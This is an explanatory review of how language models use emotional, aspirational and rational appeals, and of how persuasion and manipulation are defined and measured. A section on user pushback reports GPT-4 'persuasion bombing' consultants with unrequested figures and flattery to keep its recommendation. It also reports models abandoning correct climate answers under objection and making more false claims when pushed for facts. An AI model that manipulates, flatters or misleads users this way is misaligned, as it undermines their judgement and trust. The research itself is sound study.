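# Emotional and rational appeals in AI-generated persuasion, and how manipulative advertising is detected

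## What are emotional, aspirational and rational appeals?

An appeal is the way a message tries to persuade its audience. A rational appeal offers facts, product features, evidence or reasons. An emotional appeal evokes a feeling such as joy, fear, pride or sympathy. An aspirational appeal is an emotional appeal that links a product or choice to the person the audience would like to be. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write any of these appeals on request and tailor the wording to a single reader.

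Any of these appeals can be honest or dishonest, though people easily assume that factual ones are trustworthy and emotional ones are tricks. For example, a seller can invent a fact, and a charity can describe a real famine in a way that rightly upsets people.

### Aristotle's three means of persuasion

Most later classifications of appeals descend from the one in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a treatise of the fourth century BC. Aristotle listed three means of persuasion that a speaker can build into a speech. Logos is the argument. Pathos is the emotional state the speech puts its listeners in. Ethos is the speaker's character as it comes across in the speech, and Aristotle thought it might be the most effective of the three.

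Aristotle knew that a speaker can fake each of them. He described logos as resting on "proof, or apparent proof", and he catalogued arguments that only seem to prove something, partly so that a speaker could catch an opponent using them. For ethos, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains that speakers must come across as competent, virtuous and well-disposed towards the audience through what they say. They can do this without actually being virtuous.

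Aristotle seems to contradict himself on pathos. The opening chapter of his *Rhetoric* compares moving a judge to anger, envy or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it, but the next chapter lists stirring emotion among the proper means of persuasion. Scholars once blamed a clumsy editor. A more recent reading is that Aristotle objected to ready-made emotional devices that lie "outside the subject", but accepted emotion that arises from the case itself. For example, he defined anger as a pained desire for revenge for an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants to anger a jury must convince it that someone was slighted and didn't deserve it. If that is true, the anger is grounded in the case. Checking whether a feeling is a response to something in the matter at hand is still about the best rough test of an emotional appeal.

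### How marketing researchers divide appeals

Marketing research mostly uses two categories, under many names. In *How to Advertise and Build Brand Knowledge Globally*, Zarantonello, Schmitt and Jedidi (2014) treat four pairs of terms as versions of one classic distinction: rational and emotional, informational and transformational, utilitarian and value-expressive, and hard-sell and soft-sell. Their own terms are "functional", for advertisements that refer to a product's features and benefits, and "experiential", for those that evoke sensations, feelings, imaginations and lifestyles.

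"Rational" and "emotional" overlap heavily with "informational" and "transformational", but the first pair describes what a message appeals to in its audience, while the second describes what it does for the product. Okazaki and Mueller (2008), in *Evolution in the usage of localised appeals*, explain that an informational approach presents factual information, while a transformational approach adds an emotional experience to using the brand. A transformational coffee advertisement, for example, tries to change how drinking the coffee feels. *Informing, transforming, and persuading*, which models how advertising affects brand choice, reports that transformative effects seem to become more important over time, while informative effects become less important. This is plausible, since a buyer who already knows the price learns little from hearing it again.

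The distinction between hard-sell and soft-sell appeals is less clear. Okazaki and Mueller recount a comparison of magazine advertisements from 1978, in which American advertisers stressed brand names, recommendations and advantages over competitors, while Japanese advertisers conveyed mood through a beautiful scene or an emotional story. Practitioners readily recognise the contrast, but *Measuring Soft-Sell Versus Hard-Sell Advertising Appeals* (2010) notes that neither term has a generally accepted definition, and that researchers had typically used a single question to classify each advertisement as one or the other.

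Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, argue convincingly that the distinction between hard sell and soft sell combines two separate things, the type of appeal and how explicit the promotion is. Overt advertising draws attention to itself, for instance through glowing language or by taking up much of the text. Covert advertising hides its purpose, for instance by mentioning a product as one option among several. Either can be rational or emotional, which gives four styles. A passing mention of a phone's battery life, for example, is covert and rational, a combination that fits neither hard sell nor soft sell. The researchers used the four styles to test software that detects advertisements in chatbot answers. They also note a possible third type of appeal, the moral appeal, which addresses the audience's beliefs about what is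 right.

A single advertisement can use more than one type of appeal. A detergent commercial, for example, can show both that the product removes stains and that the family is pleased. Zarantonello and colleagues studied 257 television commercials for household cleaners and had two experts judge how functional and how experiential each one was, rather than assign it to one category. They cite earlier work which found that commercials combining information with emotion had the strongest effect on attitudes to a brand.

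Aspirational appeals have no category of their own in these schemes, but they belong on the emotional side. The definition of experiential advertising includes "lifestyles", which suggests aspiration. Zarantonello and colleagues also draw on the idea from earlier research that people buy global brands to take part in an "aspired-to" global consumer culture. *The relative impacts of experiential and transformational benefits on consumer-brand relationship*, a survey of 373 university students about cosmetics, counts self-esteem and self-expression as the transformational benefits of a brand. Status appeals are closely related, and in the 1978 magazines almost twice as many Japanese as American advertisements used one.

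An aspirational appeal differs from other emotional appeals because it concerns who the buyer might become. Fear in an insurance advertisement, for example, concerns what might happen to the buyer. Aspirational copy is hard to police because a line such as "For people who finish what they start" makes no claim that anyone could check.

### Cialdini's principles of influence

The psychologist Robert Cialdini instead classified influence by the social habit that a persuader exploits. His six principles appear below, each with a definition based on *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) and an invented line from a phone advertisement.

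| Principle | The habit behind it | In a phone advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People trust experts instead of forming their own opinion | "Network engineers carry this phone." |
| Social proof | People go along with what many others have already done | "Two million people switched last year." |
| Scarcity | A limited supply causes discomfort and hurries decisions | "Only 200 left in blue." |
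| Commitment and consistency | People who have agreed once find the next request harder to refuse | "You chose our headphones, so finish the set." |
| Liking | People say yes to those they like or resemble | "Designed by parents who drop things too." |
| Reciprocity | A gift or favour leaves a sense of debt | "Enjoyed your free month? Stay with us." |

These principles can appeal to reason, emotion or both. "Only 200 left in blue" is a factual claim about stock, but it works largely through the discomfort of missing out. Saying that a phone has two million customers can offer evidence that it is decent or invite the buyer to belong. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues asked twelve language models for rational or emotional arguments about controversial topics such as the death penalty. Social proof was the most frequent principle whichever kind they requested, and their judges found it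 in 59% of 517 answers.

Honest and dishonest persuaders can use the same principles. Following a real expert's advice is often sensible, for example, and a persuader who invents an expert exploits that habit.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments, defines persuasion as a deliberate effort to shift what someone thinks, feels or does towards a chosen end. The definition covers both honest and dishonest methods, so it includes a doctor who explains a test result and a swindler who presents a forged one.

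Deception is narrower because it requires causing a false belief, whether by a false statement or by a misleading selection or omission. A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, but after decades of trying, philosophers have not agreed on precisely what that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of their proposals into three families.

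One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still deliberated. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a popular variant that defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits covert advertising well but fits nagging and peer pressure badly, because their targets always notice them. Other philosophers count any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is far too broad because it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. One could reply that some appeals to emotion are themselves rational, but that still leaves the question of which ones are.

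Rival accounts treat manipulation as trickery. It includes deception, which tricks a person into a false belief, but also covers tricking a person into other faulty states of mind. In Robert Noggle's version, a belief is faulty if it is false, attention is faulty if it is focused on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation. The trickery account fits advertising rather well. The encyclopedia's example is the Marlboro man, whose vitality advertisers associated with a product that causes lung cancer. That association can mislead even if every sentence in the advertisement is true. But the account again fails to cover nagging and emotional blackmail, because they need not trick anyone.

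The remaining group of theories starts from those cases and treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. A patient who takes a drug only because the doctor would otherwise be upset has given in to such pressure. Few defenders of this view think pressure explains every case, so several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will define it.

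Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertising that does not inform can manipulate, while Robert Arrington held that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone. Advertising that gives accurate information is less likely to manipulate, but it still can, because the advertiser selects the information. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures are equivalent.

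A philosopher's definition of manipulation has to cover cases that no regulator wants to pursue, such as a teenager's nagging. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but still proposes a legal right against manipulation. He argues that an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. Much of what counts as manipulation in ordinary speech, or on the pressure account, would then remain legal.

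### Four advertisements for one phone

Suppose that a phone plays video for 20 hours on one charge and makes clear video calls. Its maker considers four advertisements:

1. "Plays 20 hours of video on one charge."
2. "Plays 40 hours of video on one charge."
3. "See your grandmother laugh on Sunday, even from the other side of the world."
4. "Could you forgive yourself if your daughter called for help tonight and your old phone was dead?"

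The two battery claims are both rational appeals and differ by a single digit. One is true and the other is a lie, and finding out which requires testing the phone rather than analyzing the claims' style.

The grandmother line appeals to affection and gives no evidence. It is still fair, because the phone works as advertised and the pleasure of seeing a relative laugh is a good reason to want a video call. In Aristotle's terms, the feeling is relevant to the subject.

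The line about the daughter contains no false statement, since it is a question. It plays on fear and guilt out of proportion to a small risk that a cheap charger would also remove. On the trickery account, it is manipulative because the guilt does not suit the situation. It could also be manipulative on the pressure account, since it makes refusing emotionally harder. It is less clearly manipulative on the hidden-influence account, because most adults can see what the advertiser is trying to do. Two careful judges could therefore disagree about this advertisement without either misreading it, and any count of "manipulative" messages depends on the definition used.

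The maker could also mislead buyers with either a rational or an emotional appeal. "Up to 40 hours of battery life" might be accurate with the screen off but would still deceive most buyers. A touching story from an invented customer would be both emotional and false.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The most direct way to measure a message's persuasive effect is to compare people who saw it with people who did not. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment with propaganda articles written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the article's thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who read one, an effect of about 19 percentage points. Other researchers question the same people before and after they see a message. In one such study, participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100, and their belief fell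 by about a fifth after a conversation with the later model GPT-4.

In a forced-choice study, a judge picks the more persuasive of two messages or clicks on one of several advertisements. This takes fewer resources than measuring whether people change their minds. Other studies ask for a rating of how convincing a message is. Noels and colleagues class all of these measures as proxies because they record how a message came across, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Another weakness of forced choice is that it always produces a winner, even when neither message would persuade anyone.

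Purchases and donations are the strongest evidence of whether an appeal works, but also the rarest. Many researchers instead ask participants what they intend to buy or give, and those intentions can be poor predictors of what people actually do.

Ratings of persuasiveness, changes in opinion and willingness to spend money can give different results because they measure different things. A reader can admire an argument and still disagree with it, or change their mind without spending any money. Readers who already agree with a message may rate it highly without changing their opinion. Timing matters too, since most experiments measure opinion within minutes and few researchers contact participants again weeks later. In one set of experiments that Noels and colleagues review, ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's psychological profiles. The messages sometimes increased how much people were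 willing to pay or donate, but these effects were smaller and less consistent than the effects on how persuasive people found the messages.

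## How does a model's writing change when it is asked for emotion or for reason?

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues found that when a language model is asked for an emotional argument, it uses more emotional words but also more words about thinking, such as "know" and "would". They called the second effect a paradox, but the way their software counts words explains most of it.

### How LIWC works

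Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that has a list of words for each of its psychological categories and reports what percentage of a text's words are on each list. A word can be on more than one list.

Here are two invented lines for a phone advertisement, each ten words long:

1. "You would never forget that she felt afraid and alone."
2. "It plays for 20 hours because the battery is larger."

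Suppose LIWC's "cognition" category, for words about thinking, includes "would", "never", "forget", "felt" and "because", and its "affect" category, for words about feeling, includes "afraid" and "alone". The line about the frightened daughter then scores 40% for cognition and 20% for affect, while the battery line scores 10% for cognition and 0% for affect. The daughter line scores four times as high for cognition, even though only the battery line gives a reason for anything.

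The real lists are far longer, and LIWC divides cognition into narrower groups. It counts "because" as causation, "felt" as insight, "never" as all-or-none thinking, and "would" as discrepancy, a category for words about how things could or should be. These counts cannot show whether a reason supports its conclusion or whether the battery lasts 20 hours.

LIWC also produces a few summary scores. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt persuasion to a particular listener, describes two of them. "Analytic" rates how formal and logical the writing is, and "Authentic" rates how personal and self-revealing it is. A chatty, intimate message can score high on cognition words and low on Analytic, so a text that is "more rational" according to LIWC could have either more cognition words or a higher Analytic score.

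### Twelve models and three prompts

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral. The models are now old, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest. The researchers used three kinds of prompt on topics such as abortion, illegal immigration and climate change. The baseline prompt, run 60 times per model, asked only for arguments to change someone's mind. The other two asked for "emotional arguments" or "rational arguments", and also included the target's gender, current belief and level of some personality trait.

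When prompted for emotion, the models used more emotional language, with affect words reaching 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in almost every model. Words for anxiety and sadness became more common but stayed rare. Even in the model with the highest anxiety score, only about one word in 220 expressed anxiety.

Anger words showed the opposite pattern. They were more common in the rational answers than in the emotional ones, and most common in the baseline answers of most models. The researchers suggest that rational arguments refer more often to frustration and criticism. Hostile words may also be common in writing on these topics, and emotional answers may dilute them with words of sympathy and hope.

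The emotional answers scored highest on nearly every cognition category. They had more words for insight, memory, discrepancy and all-or-none thinking. They also had more words expressing both tentativeness and certainty, which is odd if these categories measure how sure an argument sounds.

After looking at single words, the researchers checked a random tenth of the emotional and rational answers, 517 in all, for Cialdini's principles. Four judges with backgrounds in psychology, sociology and AI read these answers, and a principle counted as present if at least three judges saw it. The sample included no emotional answers from Claude 3 Sonnet.

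| Principle | Share of the 517 answers | Kind of prompt that produced it more often |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 59% | Emotional, though common in both |
| Authority | 45.6% | Rational |
| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% | Emotional |
| Liking | 27.1% | Emotional |
| Scarcity | 8.3% | Emotional |
| Reciprocity | 1.9% | No significant difference |

An emotional answer about the death penalty might tell readers that they have always believed in mercy (commitment) and that the writer shares their grief for victims (liking). A rational one might report what criminologists think (authority) and how many countries have abolished executions (social proof).

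Models differed a good deal, however. GPT-3.5 relied on commitment alone when asked for emotion, while Claude 3 Opus also used scarcity and authority.

Models told to "use rational arguments" appealed to authority strikingly often. Such appeals rely on readers trusting someone else's reasoning rather than following an argument themselves. The judges recorded only that an answer invoked experts and did not check that the experts existed.

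### Do emotional prompts produce better reasoning?

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues concluded that emotional prompts "can still generate complex and persuasive rational arguments". Their word counts do not support this.

Of the researchers' nine indicators of rational persuasion, causation is the closest to reasoning, because giving a reason usually takes a word like "because" or "therefore". It is also the clearest exception to their paradox. Only Meta's two Llama models used more causal words under the emotional prompt than under the other prompts, while every other model used the most under either the rational or the baseline prompt. When asked for emotion, most models wrote more about what people know, feel, remember and wish, and less about cause and effect.

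One would expect that pattern in emotional writing. A sentence such as "I know how you would feel if you lost him" has many cognition words because it describes states of mind. This would also explain why words of doubt and certainty increased together, since people express both when they talk about their inner lives. The researchers instead attribute the doubt words to personalization and the certainty words to the confidence that emotional persuasion requires. Their explanation could be right, but it requires a separate cause for each category.

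An argument can contain many causal words and still be bad. "The moon is cheese because Tuesday is blue," for example, has a causal word but no reasoning. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compared arguments by people and models on perceived persuasiveness and formal logic. Models led on perceived persuasiveness but ranked much lower on logic, while humans showed the opposite pattern. The paper attributes the models' appeal to fluency, clear structure and confident framing, which a reader could easily mistake for rigor.

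The baseline is also flawed, because only the emotional and rational prompts described the target. A difference between either of them and the baseline could therefore come from the personal details. A model told that it is addressing an anxious woman may write "I understand how you feel" whatever style the prompt requests. This weakens the claims that asking for any kind of persuasion deepens a model's reasoning and that models lean towards rational persuasion by default. The comparison between emotional and rational prompts is much more reliable, because both included the same kinds of detail. A fourth prompt, with the personal details but no instruction about style, would have been an easy fix.

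### How models write compared with people

Comparisons with human writers give better evidence of models' default style. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, collected messages supporting a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban in late 2022. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote half of the messages, and members of the public wrote the rest. For the smoking ban, the models and the people were given the same prompt, which asked for a persuasive message of about 200 words and didn't mention emotion or reason, and the human writers competed for a $100 bonus. The researchers then analyzed the messages with LIWC.

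| Measure | AI messages | Human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic score | 82.8 | 58.9 |
| Authentic score | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Words of more than seven letters | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| "I" and similar words | 0.01% | 0.66% |
| "We" and similar words | 2.57% | 1.47% |
| Negations | 0.78% | 1.93% |
| Emotional tone (no significant difference) | 17.4 | 14.1 |

People used "I" or a similar word about once per message, and the models almost never did, which largely fits the models' low Authentic score. A low score isn't a sign of dishonesty. A person arguing for a smoking ban can describe a father's lung cancer, but a model would be lying if it did the same, even though its Authentic score would rise.

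Readers rated the AI authors as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human authors, and less inclined to tell stories. The gaps were modest, from about 3 points for logic to 9 for storytelling. Prejudice about machines can't explain them, because about 94% of people who read an AI message in the gun study thought a human had written it. Readers did not check any facts, so the ratings show only that the messages seemed well informed. The AI and human messages changed opinions by similar amounts.

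Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, made a similar comparison with arguments from an experiment at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It covered 56 claims, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. He measured reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of American schooling that a reader needs:

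Grade = 0.39 × (average words per sentence) + 11.8 × (average syllables per word) − 15.59

Claude 3 Opus wrote at a grade level of 13.3 and the human writers at 12.2. Bai and colleagues had found almost exactly the same 1.1-grade gap for OpenAI's models. Claude also used a more varied vocabulary and more moral language. About 12 words in each of its arguments matched a dictionary of moral words, compared with 10 for people. "Suffering", "dignity" and "protect" were typical of Claude, while "love" and "country" were typical of people.

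Carrasco-Farré found no difference in emotional content, but his measure could easily have missed one. It adds points for positive words and subtracts points for negative ones, so an argument full of both grief and hope scores close to zero, as does a text with no emotional words.

His statistical tests probably also overstate how certain the differences are. The dataset has 672 rows for the model, which is 56 claims times four prompts times three, and all the word counts he reports are multiples of three. This suggests that each argument appears once for each of the three people who rated it, and that he had only 224 distinct model arguments. The repeats would hardly affect the averages, but they would inflate the sample size used in the tests.

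One prompt asked Claude 3 Opus for a compelling case, another for logical reasoning, and a third for an expert's mix of emotion, logic and credibility. A fourth allowed it to invent facts and sources. All four produced more moral language than people used, so asking for logic does not remove the moral appeal from a model's writing. Only the expert prompt produced a slightly more positive tone than human writing, and it was also the only one whose text was no harder to read. When the model was free to deceive, its arguments contained more words about harm and cheating than the human ones. Readers can't rely on a cool tone as a sign that the facts are real.

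### Do newer models write the same way?

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 in everyday conversations where nobody had asked for persuasion. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and had models play the users in thousands of simulated chats. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, then labeled the persuasive techniques in each reply, and the researchers compared the results with popular human answers to the same questions.

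Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human replies. The human replies used more negative emotion and personal testimony. This pattern held across 15 ways the simulated users responded, and it matches what Bai and colleagues saw in much older models.

The topic mattered more. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall, and positive emotional appeals also became more common. Style also varied by model, so any "default style of AI" is only a rough average. Claude Sonnet 4 used logic and evidence especially often, while Qwen3 used far more positive emotion and affirmation than the others.

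All but three of 7,657 model replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of human answers. The models' rate is probably so high mainly because the labeling scheme counts giving reasons as a technique, so nearly any helpful explanation qualifies. Logical appeals were most common on the forum where people ask for simple explanations. Models also tend to write long replies, which leaves more room for a technique to appear.

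This tendency to supply information seems to matter for persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to how much information it can produce quickly.

None of this newer work repeats the comparison of emotional, rational and baseline prompts, but two papers use designs that would improve it. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) built eight charity chatbots, one for each combination of emotional or rational reasoning, optimistic or pessimistic attitude, and authoritative or submissive manner. This makes it possible to separate the effect of emotional reasoning from that of, for example, a pessimistic attitude. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) pairs each human text with AI versions of it, so differences in wording can't just come from differences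 in topic. Using both designs with current models would show how much of the emotional shift in the twelve older models remains.

### What happens when a user pushes back

Users can also change a model's style unintentionally by questioning its answer. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, in which Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports 72, apparently because only that many tried to check the model's output. Their conversations contained 4,339 prompts.

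The researchers call what they saw "persuasion bombing". As Walsh describes it, GPT-4 first answered a consultant's challenge with more statistics supporting its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but kept the recommendation. When questioned further, it mixed all three of Aristotle's means of persuasion. It used ethos by displaying its calculations or describing its errors as minor, logos by offering precise-looking figures and comparisons, and pathos by agreeing with the consultant and writing about what "we" could achieve.

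According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, GPT-4 produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested, which could overwhelm consultants into overriding their own judgment. Each figure is a rational appeal and could be true. But if consultants give in because checking every figure is exhausting, the model has bypassed their judgment, which is manipulation under the working definition.

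It is unclear how far this generalizes. Stephen Downes objects that the researchers tested a model from 2023 and that their task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that people normally defend their work when someone asks them to validate it. These are fair points. If two brands are both reasonable investments, a model that keeps recommending the same one may just be consistent. The consultants also seem to have decided for themselves how hard to push, and they presumably pushed hardest where the answers were worst, so it is difficult to tell how much of the escalation their pushing caused.

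More recent evidence suggests the opposite. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report from University College London and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science. Its researchers disputed correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, most at the first objection. Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using false claims about climate change in 27 conversations, and one of the three gave way.

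The two results may be compatible. In many of their prompts, the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions, which invites a defense, while the climate researchers disputed answers to factual questions, which invites agreement. GPT-4's apologies and flattery also look like the same tendency to please the user, although it kept its recommendation. If so, models have no general tendency to defend or abandon their answers, and the fault is that their replies depend too little on whether the objection is sound. Testing this would require sound and unsound objections to both right and wrong answers, and neither study had all four combinations.

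## Do AI systems persuade better with facts or with feelings?

Facts work better than feelings for changing opinions. In the largest experiments so far, language models shifted political views most when researchers told them to provide information. A model that argued people out of conspiracy theories was about two-thirds less effective when it could not use evidence. This advantage does not extend to getting people to act. When the goal was to get people to sign real petitions, providing information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, although it still worked.

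### Eight ways to argue about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Most participants chatted with a model for an average of nine minutes about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers then compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

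Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to give lots of high-quality facts and evidence. Three others relied more on feeling or rapport: the model was told to share stories about personal experiences (storytelling), connect the issue to the listener's own values (moral reframing), or draw out the listener's views before offering any arguments (deep canvassing). The remaining three told the model to appeal to what other people think, use techniques from parliamentary debates, or choose among all these strategies.

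The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than giving the model no strategy.

This is strong evidence that information helps persuade, but weaker evidence against emotional appeals. None of the eight prompts simply asked the model to make people afraid, angry or sympathetic. The basic prompt probably produced plenty of facts too, since models tend to argue from logic and evidence unless asked to do otherwise. The extra 2.3 points therefore mostly measure what models gain by using more facts, not what they would lose by using feelings instead.

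### Persuasion without facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this more directly in *Just the Facts*. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 try to change their minds. Participants first described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Most were confident, with an average rating of about 82. After a standard conversation, in which the model answered with reasons and evidence, belief fell by 10.9 points.

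Another group talked to a model instructed to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. It still called the theory false, but then used analogies, stories and appeals to feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message included an appeal to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. Participants' belief in the theory fell by only 3.8 points.

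For a third group, the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them, and it dropped much of its warmth and rapport but kept its facts. Belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard conversation, so reducing the warmth did not detectably weaken the effect. Removing the facts had made the fall in belief about seven points smaller.

This result should be read with caution. The prompt without facts also ruled out logical reasoning and citing sources, so it is unclear which restriction mattered most. Taking away a model's best arguments also doesn't test how persuasive it is when asked to write a moving appeal.

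Conspiracy theories are also a favorable case for facts. Most of the popular ones are false, so the evidence is mainly on one side, and the believer has just listed the exact claims the model needs to rebut. A political question such as whether to admit more immigrants depends partly on values, which statistics cannot settle. However, Costello and colleagues point to similar results from politics. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, AI canvassers became far less persuasive when they could not use factual claims.

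Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, add a useful comparison. They had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Participants received one of four treatments:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to their traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
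- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counseling in which the model asked questions and built on the participant's own answers.

The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment, although the researchers had expected it to work best, and it had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The other treatments moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with little difference between them. The interview was the only treatment in which the model offered no new information or arguments, so its weak results fit the other evidence. But it wasn't an emotional appeal either, and the researchers did not vary how many facts the other treatments contained.

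Argyle and colleagues also found that a conversation persuaded no better than a single message, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The length of the conversations might explain the difference, since Argyle and colleagues' treatments took a few minutes at most, which left a model less time to add anything a good message would not already contain.

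### More claims, less accuracy

To find out why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, but it is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99) because it compares only eight prompts across a handful of experiments.

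The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

But many of the additional claims were wrong. A model with web search scored every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that standard, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The prompt had asked for high-quality facts, so the models had not been told to lie.

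Twenty-five claims at 62% accuracy are about 15 true claims and 10 false ones, while ten claims at 78% accuracy are about 8 true and 2 false. A person who talked to GPT-4o under the information prompt therefore heard about twice as many true claims, but more than four times as many false ones. Accuracy may have fallen because the model used its best-documented facts first and then weaker ones, though the researchers did not test this.

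Being false probably did not make the claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to use fabricated information, it did not become significantly more persuasive, and its estimated effect was 0.73 points smaller. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions in the three experiments. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict more persuasion.

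When the researchers trained open models on conversations that had already persuaded people, the models' accuracy rose by 4.9 points and their persuasiveness stayed about the same. So developers could probably remove many false claims without making a model noticeably less convincing.

Newer models may use even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion prompt from the earlier experiments on 60 of the same issues with a more recent model. That model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the earlier experiments. The newer model is the obvious explanation for the increase, but this was not a controlled comparison.

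### AI against debaters and canvassers

If information is what persuades, AI should have an advantage over people because it can produce information instantly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models all used the information strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments.

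The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9, relative to a chat on a neutral topic. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. These were text chats between strangers, in which canvassers couldn't use their voice or manner, so the result may not hold when they talk to people in person.

In 71% of the human conversations that the researchers analyzed, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison could reflect who chose which approach and how skilled they were.

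The researchers then invited the debaters back and let 43 of them train with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see how much each of their past conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they used 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the value of facts, because the increase was only about 1.6 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would have been worth half a point.

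In the most informative test, the researchers limited some of the AI models to roughly the message length and response time of trained debaters. A normal AI reply was 294 words long and took less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared, and the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

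### Is it really the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuades better than humans because it delivers more information, which is probably at least partly right. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This analysis used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than word count. When the researchers limited the AI, participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7.

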